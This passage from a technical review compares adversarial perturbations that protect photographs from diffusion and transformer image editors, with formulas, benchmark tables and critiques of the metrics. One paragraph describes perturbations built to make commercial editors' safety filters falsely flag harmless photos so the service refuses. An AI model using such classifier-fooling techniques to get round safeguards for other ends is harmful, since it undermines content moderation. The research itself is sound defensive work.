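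With a budget of 8/255 and an edit strength of 0.7, VOID's average FID on Stable Diffusion v1.5 was 326 over five datasets and three editing methods. Smooth, which attacks the denoiser's noise predictions, scored 161, PhotoGuard 23, and random noise about 6. Most edits of VOID-protected pictures look like pure noise. In an ablation test, the variance term alone scored 318 and the complete method 306, so the encoder attack accounts for nearly all of the disruption.

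### Why the variance matters less in InstructPix2Pix

Neither group tested InstructPix2Pix. Its public code takes the mode of the encoder's distribution as the source latent. The mode of a Gaussian is its mean, so the edit does not use the variance.

VOID's variance term could affect this editor only indirectly, by also moving the mean. The encoder computes the mean and the variance from mostly the same layers, so a perturbation that raises the variance may also move the mean. Qiu and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between protected and clean latents was about 0.65 for earlier protections and close to zero for VOID. If they sampled the latents at random, a large $\sigma$ would produce that low similarity even if the mean hadn't moved. The result therefore doesn't show that VOID would hide a photograph from an editor that uses the mean.

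PCA− looks more promising here because it targets the mean. InstructPix2Pix also happens to use an array of zeros to represent "no photograph", the empty image input in its guidance formula. If the attack brought the mean all the way to zero, the formula would reduce to

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_T\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)]$$

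and the editor would generate a picture from the instruction alone. The reconstructions on Stable Diffusion show that the attack gets only part of the way, so this is the most it could achieve, and somebody would have to test how close it comes.

### Models with the same or a related encoder

If two models share an encoder, a perturbation shifts the latent by the same amount in both. The denoiser then determines whether the edit fails.

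Guo and colleagues computed perturbations with the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and found almost no difference between their effects. For edits on 1.5 with an empty prompt, the LPIPS was 0.6170 and 0.6171, respectively. They infer that the weakness comes from the structure of these encoders rather than from one particular model. However, versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same autoencoder, so this comparison couldn't have revealed a dependence on the encoder.

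They also tested perturbations made with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder on Stable Diffusion XL and on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose encoder is fine-tuned from the 1.5 encoder. Posterior collapse ranked first among the five protections on all five measures. Because they rescaled each measure so that the best protection scores 1, the results show the ranking but not how much of the effect transferred.

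Qiu and colleagues computed every perturbation on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and measured the FID of the resulting edits. DreamShaper is a community-tuned model, and LCM is a distilled model that needs only a few denoising steps. The first four columns are for SDEdit.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | DreamShaper | LCM | FLUX.1 Kontext | FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
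| VOID | 299 | 301 | 310 | 304 | 105 | 87 |
| Smooth | 121 | 108 | 64 | 87 | 28 | 20 |

VOID lost none of its effect on the other Stable Diffusion models, while Smooth lost almost half of its effect on DreamShaper. This makes sense if developers change the denoiser more than the encoder when they adapt a model. It also suggests that one perturbation aimed at the encoder can protect an image from a whole family of models.

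Both protections had much less effect on the FLUX editors, though VOID still beat random noise, which scored 8 on Kontext and 11 on Klein. Qiu and colleagues describe the damaged FLUX edits as having wrong colours and distorted content, whereas the Stable Diffusion edits turned into noise. The effect may be weaker because the FLUX editors use the mean of the distribution, as InstructPix2Pix does, or because their encoders differ from the one that Qiu and colleagues attacked. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

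### Unrelated encoders and closed editors

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* that protections weaken substantially on editors other than the one used to compute them. In their example, an existing method, Semantic Attack, protected a photograph on Stable Diffusion 3 against the prompt "Add a lion", but had only a limited effect when they edited the same photograph with InstructPix2Pix.

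Their remedy, TDAE, adds two steps to an existing protection:

- It prefers perturbations whose effect stays nearly the same when the perturbation changes slightly. The program compares the value of the objective at the current perturbation with its value at a nearby one and penalises a large difference. The hope is that a perturbation with this stability will also survive a change of model.
- It regularly adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt so that the protected photograph gives a normal edit again, and then updates the photograph to defeat the adjusted prompt. This discourages a perturbation that works only for one exact wording.

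With TDAE, the lion edit failed on both models. Zhang and colleagues also report better protection across models in their wider tests. But *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDAE transferred weakly from InstructPix2Pix to Stable Diffusion 3. Transfer in this direction is harder and more useful, since an owner can easily compute a perturbation on an old open model but will want protection from newer ones.

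Closed commercial editors are harder still, because the owner can't inspect the encoder and may not know whether the system has one. Nasery and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and Grok-Imagine-Image with perturbations computed on FLUX Klein 4B, an open editor, with a budget of 16/255. The protections were PhotoGuard's encoder and diffusion attacks, TDAE, and BlurGuard, which shapes the perturbation's frequencies to help it survive and transfer. A vision-language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash, judged whether each edit had failed.

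None of these protections was effective on the commercial editors. Examples that came out badly damaged on the local FLUX model came out clean on the commercial ones, though some didn't follow the instruction. The test did not include EditShield or posterior collapse, but Nasery and colleagues' version of PhotoGuard's encoder attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed latents, which is EditShield's main objective without the random transformations.

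This is strong evidence against relying on a perturbation from one open model to stop a commercial editor. We can't tell from it whether the cause is a different encoder, a more robust denoiser, or preprocessing of the picture. Perturbations computed on several different encoders together might do better. Qiu and colleagues got stronger results from two Stable Diffusion versions than from one, but only on related models.

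Nasery and colleagues instead exploit the safety filter that commercial services run before editing. Their perturbation makes a harmless photograph resemble prohibited content to the filter, so the service refuses the request whatever the instruction. They report refusal rates above 88% on all three services. This protects the photograph without disturbing any latent used for editing, but it does not work against an open editor that someone runs without a filter. It also depends on moderation rules that, as Nasery and colleagues note, providers can change without notice. Purification, which removes a perturbation before editing, can weaken both this protection and attacks on the encoder.

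## SPIN and semantic injection: aiming at the edit instead of the latent distance

EditShield pushes a photograph's latent as far as it can and relies on the denoiser to turn that distance into a ruined edit. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack targets the finished picture instead, but it has to differentiate through several denoising steps. Two methods from 2026 target the edit with less computation. SPIN estimates the finished edit from an early denoising step, and semantic injection makes the editor treat every photograph as a picture of one chosen subject, such as a tiger.

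### Predicting the finished edit in one step

The noising formula mixes a clean latent with noise, so anyone who knows the noise can solve it for the clean latent. During an edit, the denoiser estimates the noise at every step. *SPIN*, from October 2026, puts that estimate into the rearranged formula:

$$\tilde z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t \mid \mathcal{E}(x+\delta),c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

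Here $c$ is the instruction and $\tilde z_0$ is the predicted latent of the finished edit. This version suits InstructPix2Pix. Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, where $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$ and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$, so the prediction is simpler:

$$\tilde z_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v_\theta(z_t,t \mid \mathcal{E}(x+\delta),c)$$

The prediction is rough in the early steps. Without guidance scales, a perfectly trained denoiser would return the average of all the clean latents that could have produced $z_t$. When $z_t$ is almost pure noise, many different edits could have produced it, so the average is blurry. The division in the first formula also magnifies the denoiser's errors, for example by a factor of about five when $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.2.

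SPIN still predicts from a very early step, because the early steps settle the picture's layout and it has to run few of them. SPIN took 16 seconds to protect a photograph against Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 8 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 311 for its diffusion attack.

### Averaging over neighbouring states

The denoiser needs an instruction, so the owner must choose one for the optimisation. The perturbation might then work only along the sequence of noisy latents that this instruction and one draw of random noise produce. SPIN tries to prevent this by sampling several continuations of the edit. It runs the shared early part of the edit, adds four different draws of noise to the result, and predicts a finished edit from each.

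InstructPix2Pix's sampler already adds fresh noise at each step, and SPIN doubles the size of that noise. The usual sampler for Stable Diffusion 3 adds none, so SPIN adds both noise and a correction meant to keep the latents in the range the denoiser was trained on.

The objective is the average cosine distance between the $K = 4$ predictions and a reference:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\langle \tilde z_0^{(k)},\, z_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|\tilde z_0^{(k)}\|_2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right)$$

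The reference $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the final latent from a complete edit of the unprotected photograph under the same instruction, computed once and kept fixed. Cosine distance is 0 when two latents point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It ignores their length, so PGD cannot change it by doubling every latent value.

SPIN starts PGD at $\delta = 0$, where an untargeted encoder attack without random transformations would have zero gradient and make no progress. SPIN's gradient is generally not zero there, because its one-step prediction differs from the finished edit even without a perturbation. Because of this difference, a large objective value is partly due to the crude prediction.

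The evidence for sampling neighbours is mixed. On InstructPix2Pix, using four candidates instead of one raised the edit LPIPS under new instructions from 0.515 to 0.554. On Stable Diffusion 3, the edit LPIPS stayed at 0.570, although the pixel error between protected and unprotected edits grew slightly. Most of the disruption comes from the one-step prediction. Under the original instructions on InstructPix2Pix, random noise scored 0.195, one candidate 0.685 and four candidates 0.697.

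### The 2026 retest of EditShield

The retest uses SPIN's 500 images, each with its original instruction and five new ones. Methods that need an instruction use only the original one during optimisation, and PGD runs for 20 steps of 1/255. The success rate is the share of edits of protected images that both Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL judge to have failed.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this success rate in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*. They object to scores that measure the distance from a single unprotected edit, because an instruction can have many good results. In their example, "make her a witch", the unprotected edit gives the woman heavy make-up and the protected edits give her a pointed hat. The pictures differ, but she is a witch in all of them. Their method, SIFM, pushes features inside the denoiser away from their normal values and shrinks them.

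The table gives success rates from *SPIN*, with the edit LPIPS for the original instructions. Higher values mean stronger protection.

| Protection | SD3, original instruction | SD3, new instructions | SD3, edit LPIPS | InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, edit LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | – | 0.280 | – | – | 0.195 |
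| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 58% | 67% | 0.325 | 83% | 82% | 0.559 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 66% | 64% | 0.395 | 83% | 81% | 0.509 |
| EditShield | 60% | 50% | 0.318 | 77% | 79% | 0.420 |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 0.539 | 85% | 82% | 0.439 |
| SIFM | 82% | 69% | 0.499 | 91% | 85% | 0.513 |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 0.673 | 94% | 91% | 0.697 |

SPIN has the highest score in every column. EditShield (labelled "ED" in the original tables) has the lowest success rate on new instructions for both editors. It scores below PhotoGuard's encoder attack in three of the four success columns, whereas Chen and colleagues ranked it above that attack.

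The success rates are hard to interpret because there is no figure for unprotected photographs. Editors sometimes fail on those too, and the judges would count such failures as successes for the protection. If perturbations never repair an edit that would otherwise have failed, unprotected edits fail no more often than edits under the weakest protection. On new instructions, that is at most 50% of the time for Stable Diffusion 3 and 79% for InstructPix2Pix.

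Let $u$ be the failure rate without protection and $p$ the rate with it. The protection must then have spoiled at least this share of the edits that would otherwise have worked:

$$\frac{p-u}{1-u}$$

With $u$ at its maximum, SPIN spoiled at least 70% of them on Stable Diffusion 3 and at least 57% on InstructPix2Pix. For EditShield, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so its success rates alone don't show that it had any effect.

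The assumption behind the ceiling may be wrong. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that perturbations can make an edit match its prompt better. This could happen when a perturbation removes details of the photograph that would otherwise constrain the edit.

The Edit LPIPS results include a random-noise control. On InstructPix2Pix, EditShield changed the edits far more than random noise did (0.420 against 0.195). On Stable Diffusion 3, it changed them only slightly more (0.318 against 0.280), and PhotoGuard's encoder attack did little better. Much of EditShield's 60% on that model may therefore be edits that would have failed anyway.

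The choice of images, instructions and judges also matters a great deal. Dong and colleagues tested EditShield on 100 images with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They used almost the same budget (0.03, or about 7.7/255) and 100 PGD steps:

| EditShield's success rate | Dong and colleagues | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, original instruction | 50% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, new instructions | 26% | 50% |
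| InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | 48% | 77% |
| InstructPix2Pix, new instructions | 36% | 79% |

A protection's absolute success rate isn't meaningful when it is about a third in one test and nearly four fifths in the other, on the same editor. Comparisons within each test are more useful. EditShield did worse than PhotoGuard's encoder attack on InstructPix2Pix in both tests, and Dong and colleagues found the wider gap (36% against 51% on new instructions).

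Dong and colleagues checked their model judges against people. On 150 edits, people and models agreed about overall success 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 76% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because people and models would agree 52% of the time if each labelled 60% of edits as failures at random.

*SPIN* reports no such check for its pair of judges. Its prompt also states that the photograph was protected, which could bias the judges toward reporting a failure. Mixing in edits of unprotected photographs, without labelling them, would address this bias and supply the missing baseline.

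### Whether later denoising weakens a latent shift

The argument for SPIN is that attacks on intermediate representations, including the encoder's latent, may lose some of their effect during the remaining denoising steps. EditShield's weak result on Stable Diffusion 3 fits this, but it may also be that twenty PGD steps moved the source latent only a little, leaving little effect for denoising to weaken. *SPIN* doesn't report how far each method moved the latent.

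A latent shift can survive denoising in a newer editor. In tests by Grebe and colleagues, EditShield ruined most edits on FLUX.2 with the same budget of 8/255, though it used 100 PGD steps instead of 20. FLUX.2 is also a rectified-flow transformer, so that design alone doesn't make an editor resistant.

One of SPIN's own experiments also suggests that later denoising doesn't generally weaken earlier deviations. SPIN steered the noisy latent away from the clean edit at different stages of denoising, and steering early changed the final picture more than steering late. However, SPIN chose the steering direction to change the result, whereas an encoder attack looks for any direction that moves the latent far.

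The direction of the shift therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps that follow it. An encoder attack may use its perturbation budget on changes that have little effect on the denoiser's output. SPIN's gradient passes through the denoiser, so PGD can steer the perturbation toward changes that affect the predicted edit.

The results for AdvDM and SIFM suggest that SPIN's perturbations also carry over better to new instructions. AdvDM and SIFM both attack intermediate quantities, yet on Stable Diffusion 3 they came within 8 points of SPIN under the original instruction. Under new instructions they fell 16 or 17 points behind. Weakening during denoising should affect both cases, so the larger gap probably reflects a difference in transfer between instructions. The sampled neighbours were meant to improve this transfer, but the LPIPS scores on Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that they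 contribute little to it.

### One wrong subject for every photograph

SPIN only requires that the edit move away from the edit of the unprotected image, so what appears in the picture depends on how the editor responds to the perturbation. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, from February 2026, chooses in advance which wrong subject should appear. It also uses a single perturbation for all photographs, as EditShield's 2023 preprint did, so protecting a new photograph only requires adding that perturbation to it.

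The method works on cross-attention, the part of the U-Net where the prompt enters. At each location in the image, the network assigns a weight to every word in the prompt, then computes the weighted sum of the vectors that represent those words. If $A$ is the matrix of weights and $V(t)$ holds the vectors for prompt $t$, the output is $\mathrm{CA}(x,t) = A\,V(t)$.

The first of two losses makes a protected photograph resemble a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as a picture of a tiger, when the prompt $t_{\text{tar}}$ names the target:

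$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}} = \sum_{\ell}\big\|\mathrm{CA}_\ell(x+\delta,\,t_{\text{tar}})-\mathrm{CA}_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},\,t_{\text{tar}})\big\|_2^2$$

The other loss pushes the photograph away from its own caption $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_{\ell}\big\|\mathrm{CA}_\ell(x+\delta,\,t)-\mathrm{CA}_\ell(x,\,t)\big\|_2^2$$

The sums run over the layers $\ell$ of the U-Net. The researchers minimised $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ over 10,000 captioned images with a budget of 10/255. If the method works, the U-Net responds to the word "tiger" when given a protected photograph of a bus much as it would when given a real photograph of a tiger.

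They argue that the output $A\,V(t)$ is a better target than the weights $A$, because only the output carries the meaning of the words. But each loss compares two images under the same prompt, so $V(t)$ is the same for both. The difference is $(A-A')\,V(t)$, which still measures only a change in the weights. Multiplying by the word vectors makes a change count more when it shifts weight between words with very different vectors. This helps in practice, raising edit LPIPS on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 0.550 with the weights alone to 0.606 with the outputs.

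Edits with an empty prompt give the clearest evidence that the perturbation carries a subject. With the footballer Ronaldo as the target, protected photographs turned into pictures of a person, while perturbations from other methods only distorted the result. The edits used Stable Diffusion v1.5 at a strength of 0.8, so at least in the published examples, an effect created inside the U-Net can survive heavy noise and a full run of denoising.

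When the prompt names its own subject, only traces of the target appear in the edited image. A "Ronaldo" perturbation sometimes gave people tanned skin, and a "tiger" perturbation sometimes added ear-like shapes. Most of the example edits followed the prompt but no longer resembled the photograph, which is the mismatch EditShield is designed to cause.

### Results across editors

The researchers computed all perturbations on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They tested image editing on versions 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 and 3 and on InstructPix2Pix, and also tested inpainting, including with FLUX. PhotoGuard had a larger perturbation budget of 16/255. Each cell gives CLIP similarity to the source (lower means stronger protection), then edit LPIPS (higher means stronger protection).

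| Editor | Similarity without protection | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 0.694 | 0.606 / 0.634 | 0.628 / 0.611 | 0.616 / 0.660 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.768 | 0.733 / 0.452 | 0.723 / 0.465 | 0.720 / 0.467 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.810 | 0.774 / 0.509 | 0.788 / 0.533 | 0.729 / 0.527 |

A single pattern did about as well as perturbations computed for each photograph, and on InstructPix2Pix it lowered similarity to the source by more than twice as much as either PhotoGuard attack. On Stable Diffusion 3 the edits still changed, but the target no longer appeared clearly in them. The target's appearance seems to depend on the model used to compute the pattern, while some of the general disruption transfers to other models.

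In the retest on MagicBrush images with InstructPix2Pix, EditShield was stronger than the universal perturbation on all six measures, with an edit LPIPS of 0.588 against 0.568 and a similarity to the source of 0.688 against 0.707. It also beat PhotoGuard's encoder attack on both scores, contrary to the results of *SPIN* and of Dong and colleagues. The universal perturbation was clearly stronger than EditShield on Stable Diffusion v1.4 (0.604 against 0.510) and v2.0 (0.660 against 0.593).

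The difference between editors may come from how they use the source latent. InstructPix2Pix adds no noise to it, so a large shift of almost any kind can do damage. The Stable Diffusion versions start from a heavily noised copy, where a pattern that the U-Net recognises as a subject may be more likely to survive. This is a guess, since the test sets also differed.

The methods differed more in human rankings than in the automatic scores. Twenty participants ranked edits of protected versions of 20 images by how well the protection disrupted the requested change, with 5 as the best score. The universal perturbation averaged 3.86, PhotoGuard's encoder attack 2.49 and its diffusion attack 2.23.

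The protection can fail when a photograph already resembles the target. For example, a "tiger" perturbation didn't protect a picture of a bear, but a "Ronaldo" one did. An owner would therefore need several perturbations and a way to choose among them. Having several would also limit the damage if someone recovered one.

Cleaning the photograph before editing it is a more general threat. GrIDPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, cut the edit LPIPS on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 0.606 to 0.410. Similarity to the source rose from 0.673 to 0.717, more than halfway back to the 0.744 of unprotected edits. PhotoGuard's encoder attack had almost the same scores after cleaning, so injecting a subject gave no clear advantage against this kind of cleaning.

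## DeContext and Copying-as-Defense: whether losing the subject stops the edit

Chen and colleagues count an edit as spoiled when EditShield makes a different girl appear in it. This stops someone who wanted a picture of the original girl, but someone who wanted any convincing fake may still have one. Of two later methods for transformer editors, DeContext lets the edit go ahead with a different person in it, while Copying-as-Defense tries to make the editor return the photograph unedited.

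### Four outcomes of one instruction

According to Wang and colleagues, a successful edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else in the picture alone, including the person's identity. A protection needs to prevent only one of these. Suppose a stranger takes a photograph of a woman in her garden and tells an editor to put her in a police uniform:

| Woman still recognisable? | Instruction followed? | What the stranger gets | What this protects |
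|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The woman in a police uniform | Nothing |
| Yes | No | The woman in her own clothes | The photograph, against manipulation |
| No | Yes | Someone else in a police uniform | The woman, against appearing in the fake |
| No | No | Someone else in ordinary clothes, or noise | Both |

If the woman only wants to stay out of fake pictures, an edit that shows someone else in a uniform is good enough. The protection is weaker if her garden or a caption still identifies her, and a face-swapping program might put her face back. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also object in *NullEdit* that the editor still produces any violent or sexual content the stranger asks for. Preventing that requires making the instruction itself fail.

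If the model returns the photograph unedited, that suits an owner who wants no altered version to exist. It wouldn't help an artist who fears imitation, because the output still has the artist's style. A noisy output would help in both cases, but it would also reveal that the image is protected, and the stranger may then try to remove the protection.

Many common scores don't separate these outcomes, as in the tests of EditShield. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a test set for protections against AI-generated nude images, similarly criticizes PSNR and SSIM. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) scores identity and instruction-following separately.

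### Perturbed photographs can follow prompts more closely

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* measures only how well the edit follows the prompt, using two automatic scores. The researchers protected photographs with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion v1.5 in image-to-image mode, using five seeds. A language model rewrote each photograph's caption into two prompts, one close to the original and one distant from it. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the distant prompt described two cats on a couch.

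On average, edits of protected photographs matched the prompt more closely than edits of clean ones. The table shows how often they matched at least as well:

| Edit | First score (CLIP-S) | Second score (PAC-S++) |
|---|---|---|
| Close caption | 54% | 62% |
| Distant caption | 62% | 68% |
| Change to an art style | 78% | 68% |

A perturbation with no effect would score about 50%, so the 54% indicates a small effect and the 78% a large one. For artworks protected with Mist or with Glaze, a tool against style imitation, the scores were 54% to 57%.

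Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 also improved the match, so the effect doesn't depend on the adversarial design. The researchers attribute the effect to the perturbation making the latent noisier throughout denoising. The denoiser replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt.

These results show that disturbing the photograph's latent doesn't necessarily stop the editor from following the text. They don't show whether the subject survived, and most of the rewritten captions ask for a different subject anyway. A good picture of two cats is hardly a misuse of a photograph of a girl, since the stranger could have generated it without her photograph.

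### How Kontext divides its attention

Kontext's transformer has 19 double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and images, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use shared weights. In every block, each generated token assigns an attention weight to every token in the joint sequence of text, generated image and source image. The weights add up to one:

$$t_q + g_q + m_q = 1$$

Here $t_q$, $g_q$ and $m_q$ are the total attention weights from generated token $q$ to the text, the generated image and the source image. For a 512 by 512 image, the sequence has 512 text tokens, 1,024 generated tokens and 1,024 source tokens. With uniform attention, the three totals would be 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40.

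If the source then received no attention and the other weights grew in proportion, the text would get 0.33 and the generated image 0.67, so the instruction would have more influence than before. If the source instead received all the attention, the text and the generated image would get none.

### DeContext: less attention to the photograph

In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried to protect photographs by maximising Kontext's prediction error. This attack, which they call Diff-PGD, produced some blur and odd lighting but left the face clear. When they instead manually stopped the generated tokens from attending to the source during an edit, Kontext generated a picture from the text alone.

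Their perturbation is meant to have the same effect through the pixels. Let $r$ be the average of $m_q$ over the generated tokens, attention heads and selected blocks. PGD maximises $1-r$ for 800 steps with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 13/255 if they run from −1 to 1). Each step uses fresh noise and an editing instruction chosen at random from a set of 60.

The attack covers only the start of denoising, when the source image most influences Kontext's prediction. At that point the generated image is almost pure noise, so the program can use random noise in its place. The selected blocks are the first 26 single-stream blocks.

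On portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset, with the prompt "a photo of this person", the face similarity between source and output fell from 0.79 to 0.12. A face detector still found a face in every output. Results for actual edits were similar:

| Instruction | Face similarity, unprotected | Face similarity, DeContext |
|---|---|---|
| Make the person very angry | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Add smoky eye makeup | 0.75 | 0.21 |
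| Have the person look at the mirror | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Add glasses | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The glasses instruction was one of the 60 used in the optimisation, so it doesn't test whether the protection works on new instructions.

Shen and colleagues wanted realistic pictures unrelated to the original person. In their survey of 20 people, they rated a protection more highly if the picture followed the prompt, so by their standard the ideal result is a picture of someone else in a police uniform.

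The method has little effect when the instruction changes the whole scene. For example, it barely changed the result for a prompt that asked for mountain hiking, a climbing pose, a backpack and snowy peaks. Kontext relies mostly on the text for such an edit and gives little attention to the photograph, so the method has little attention to remove.

### Copying-as-Defense: more attention to the photograph

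Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted the instruction to fail. They first overwrote Kontext's attention weights during editing, without perturbing any pixels. One version set $m_q$ to zero and rescaled the other weights. The other set $m_q$ to one and kept the relative weights among the source tokens. They applied each change to the first double-stream block, then to more and more blocks.

In a test on 10 full-body pictures from BodyBench, edits made with no attention to the source matched descriptions of the requested result about as well as ordinary edits did. With all attention on the source, the match got worse as more blocks were changed, and the outputs turned into copies of the input.

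They then repeated the test with a plain black source image. Forcing attention onto the source produced a black output, while removing that attention let Kontext follow the instruction. Copying explains the black output better than a broken editor does, because the ordinary photographs in the earlier test came back as copies. The evidence covers only ten images, but the change was large and visible.

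Their perturbation tries to bring every $m_q$ close to one by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|B|\,H\,|G|}\sum_{b\in B}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in G}\big(1-m_q^{(b,h)}\big)^2$$

where $B$ is the set of selected blocks, $H$ is the number of attention heads and $G$ is the set of generated tokens. For Kontext, $B$ contains the first ten double-stream blocks, and the instruction is empty. The program can stop after the tenth block, so 1,000 steps take 10.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for DeContext's 800. PhotoGuard's encoder attack takes about half a minute.

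The squaring matters because of what Abdel Magid and colleagues call token coverage, or how many of the source tokens mainly show the subject. In their close-up example, 944 of the 1,024 tokens (92%) do, compared with 322 (31%) in a full-body example, where only 49 cover the face. They argue that DeContext can reduce *average* attention by working mostly on the background.

Suppose attention to the source falls from 0.40 to 0.05 for 975 generated tokens but stays at 0.40 for the 49 that will form the face. The average over all 1,024 tokens falls to 0.07, even though the face tokens attend to the source as much as before.

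Suppose instead that the aim is to raise attention, and the 975 tokens have reached 0.95 while the 49 face tokens are still at 0.40. The face then accounts for 88% of the loss PGD still has to reduce with squaring, compared with 38% without it.

### Results on Kontext and FIBO-Edit

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested 20 real portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures with 15 instructions each and a budget of 12/255. The table gives the share of successful edits, followed by the face similarity between source and edit:

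| Protection | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full-body | FIBO-Edit, portraits | FIBO-Edit, full-body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% / 0.91 | 82% / 0.78 | 80% / 0.94 | 82% / 0.84 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 78% / 0.83 | 82% / 0.57 | 82% / 0.79 | 81% / 0.46 |
| Diff-PGD | 52% / 0.75 | 44% / 0.52 | 53% / 0.79 | 48% / 0.46 |
| DeContext | 21% / 0.35 | 25% / 0.28 | 60% / 0.73 | 66% / 0.42 |
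| Copying-as-Defense | 16% / 0.33 | 5% / 0.27 | 18% / 0.16 | 56% / 0.19 |

Across the four columns, edit success averaged 81.4% without protection, 43.0% with DeContext and 24.0% with Copying-as-Defense. The two methods were close on Kontext portraits. Diff-PGD did better than either on full-body pictures in FIBO-Edit.

A vision-language model judged success and had to reject edits that lost the person's identity as well as those that ignored the instruction, so the percentages alone don't show which part failed. PickScore, which rates how well a picture fits a description, helps separate the two. On Kontext, DeContext barely changed the score for full-body pictures (22.29, against 22.42 without protection) and raised it for portraits (21.84 against 21.05). Its edits therefore mostly lost the person's identity but still followed the instruction. Copying-as-Defense lowered the score to about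 18.7 on both test sets, so its edits usually failed to follow the instruction.

However, the copies are poor. An exact copy would have a face similarity close to 1, but these scored about 0.3 on Kontext and less than 0.2 on FIBO-Edit. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the copies as lossy and count low face similarity as an advantage, though it would be a disadvantage for an owner who wants the editor to return a recognisable, unaltered picture.

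The results give little support to the coverage argument. If DeContext had less effect on small faces, they should have stayed more recognisable in the full-body pictures than in the portraits. On Kontext, face similarity fell to 38% of its unprotected value for portraits and to 36% for full-body pictures. The two test sets also used different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of face size.

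PhotoGuard's encoder attack hardly reduced edit success, but it made faces in the full-body pictures much less recognisable. On FIBO-Edit, face similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.46, while the judge still accepted 81% of the edits. The judge probably missed changes in small faces, so the edits may have lost the subject more often than the success rates reflect.

Grebe and colleagues found a much stronger effect on FLUX.2. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, also at 12/255, reduced the success rate judged by human raters from 89% to 11% for edits within the original scene and to 7% for edits that moved the subject to a new one. FLUX.2's encoder differs from Kontext's, which may explain the stronger effect, but the studies also used different pictures and judges. The attack was weak on FIBO-Edit in both studies. Even at 32/255, human raters accepted 73% of edits on one of Grebe and colleagues' test sets,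 compared with 80% without protection.

### Whether lowering attention is the wrong direction

Abdel Magid and colleagues also reversed their objective and kept everything else the same. Lowering attention to the source reduced edit success only from 81.6% to 80.7%, while raising it reduced success to 5.1%.

This exaggerates DeContext's weakness, because the test used double-stream blocks and DeContext works on single-stream ones. Shen and colleagues had already found that attacking all the double-stream blocks left a face similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for attacking the first 26 single-stream blocks.

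Grebe and colleagues got better results from lowering attention. Their own method, VETO, maximises the entropy of the attention between the source and generated images. For one generated token, this is

$$-\sum_{j} A_j \ln A_j = -m\ln m + m\,H(p)$$

where $A_j$ is the weight on source token $j$, $m$ is the total weight on the source, $p$ is how that total is divided among the source tokens, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of that division. The value is largest when the token pays a lot of attention to the source but spreads it evenly, which gives it a blend of the whole photograph instead of the details it needs. When they lowered the total attention instead, edit success on FLUX.2 rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%, compared with 81% for unprotected pictures. On FIBO-Edit it rose more, from 10% to 29%.

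More attention to the photograph can therefore lead to copying or to a lost subject, depending on where the attention goes. The Copying-as-Defense objective rewards attention to any source token, even one from the wrong part of the picture. That may be why its copies are poor, though nobody has tested this.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also argue that lowering attention leaves another route open, because text tokens can pick up information from the photograph and pass it on. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, tested this on FLUX.2 by blocking one route at a time:

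| Blocked route | Colour lost | Style lost | Identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to text tokens | 86% | 97% | 46% |
| Source to generated image | 13% | 16% | 77% |

Colour and style reach the edited image mainly through the text tokens, whereas identity depends more on the direct route from the source image. DeContext weakens that direct route, so it is better suited to hiding a person's identity than to protecting an artist's style.

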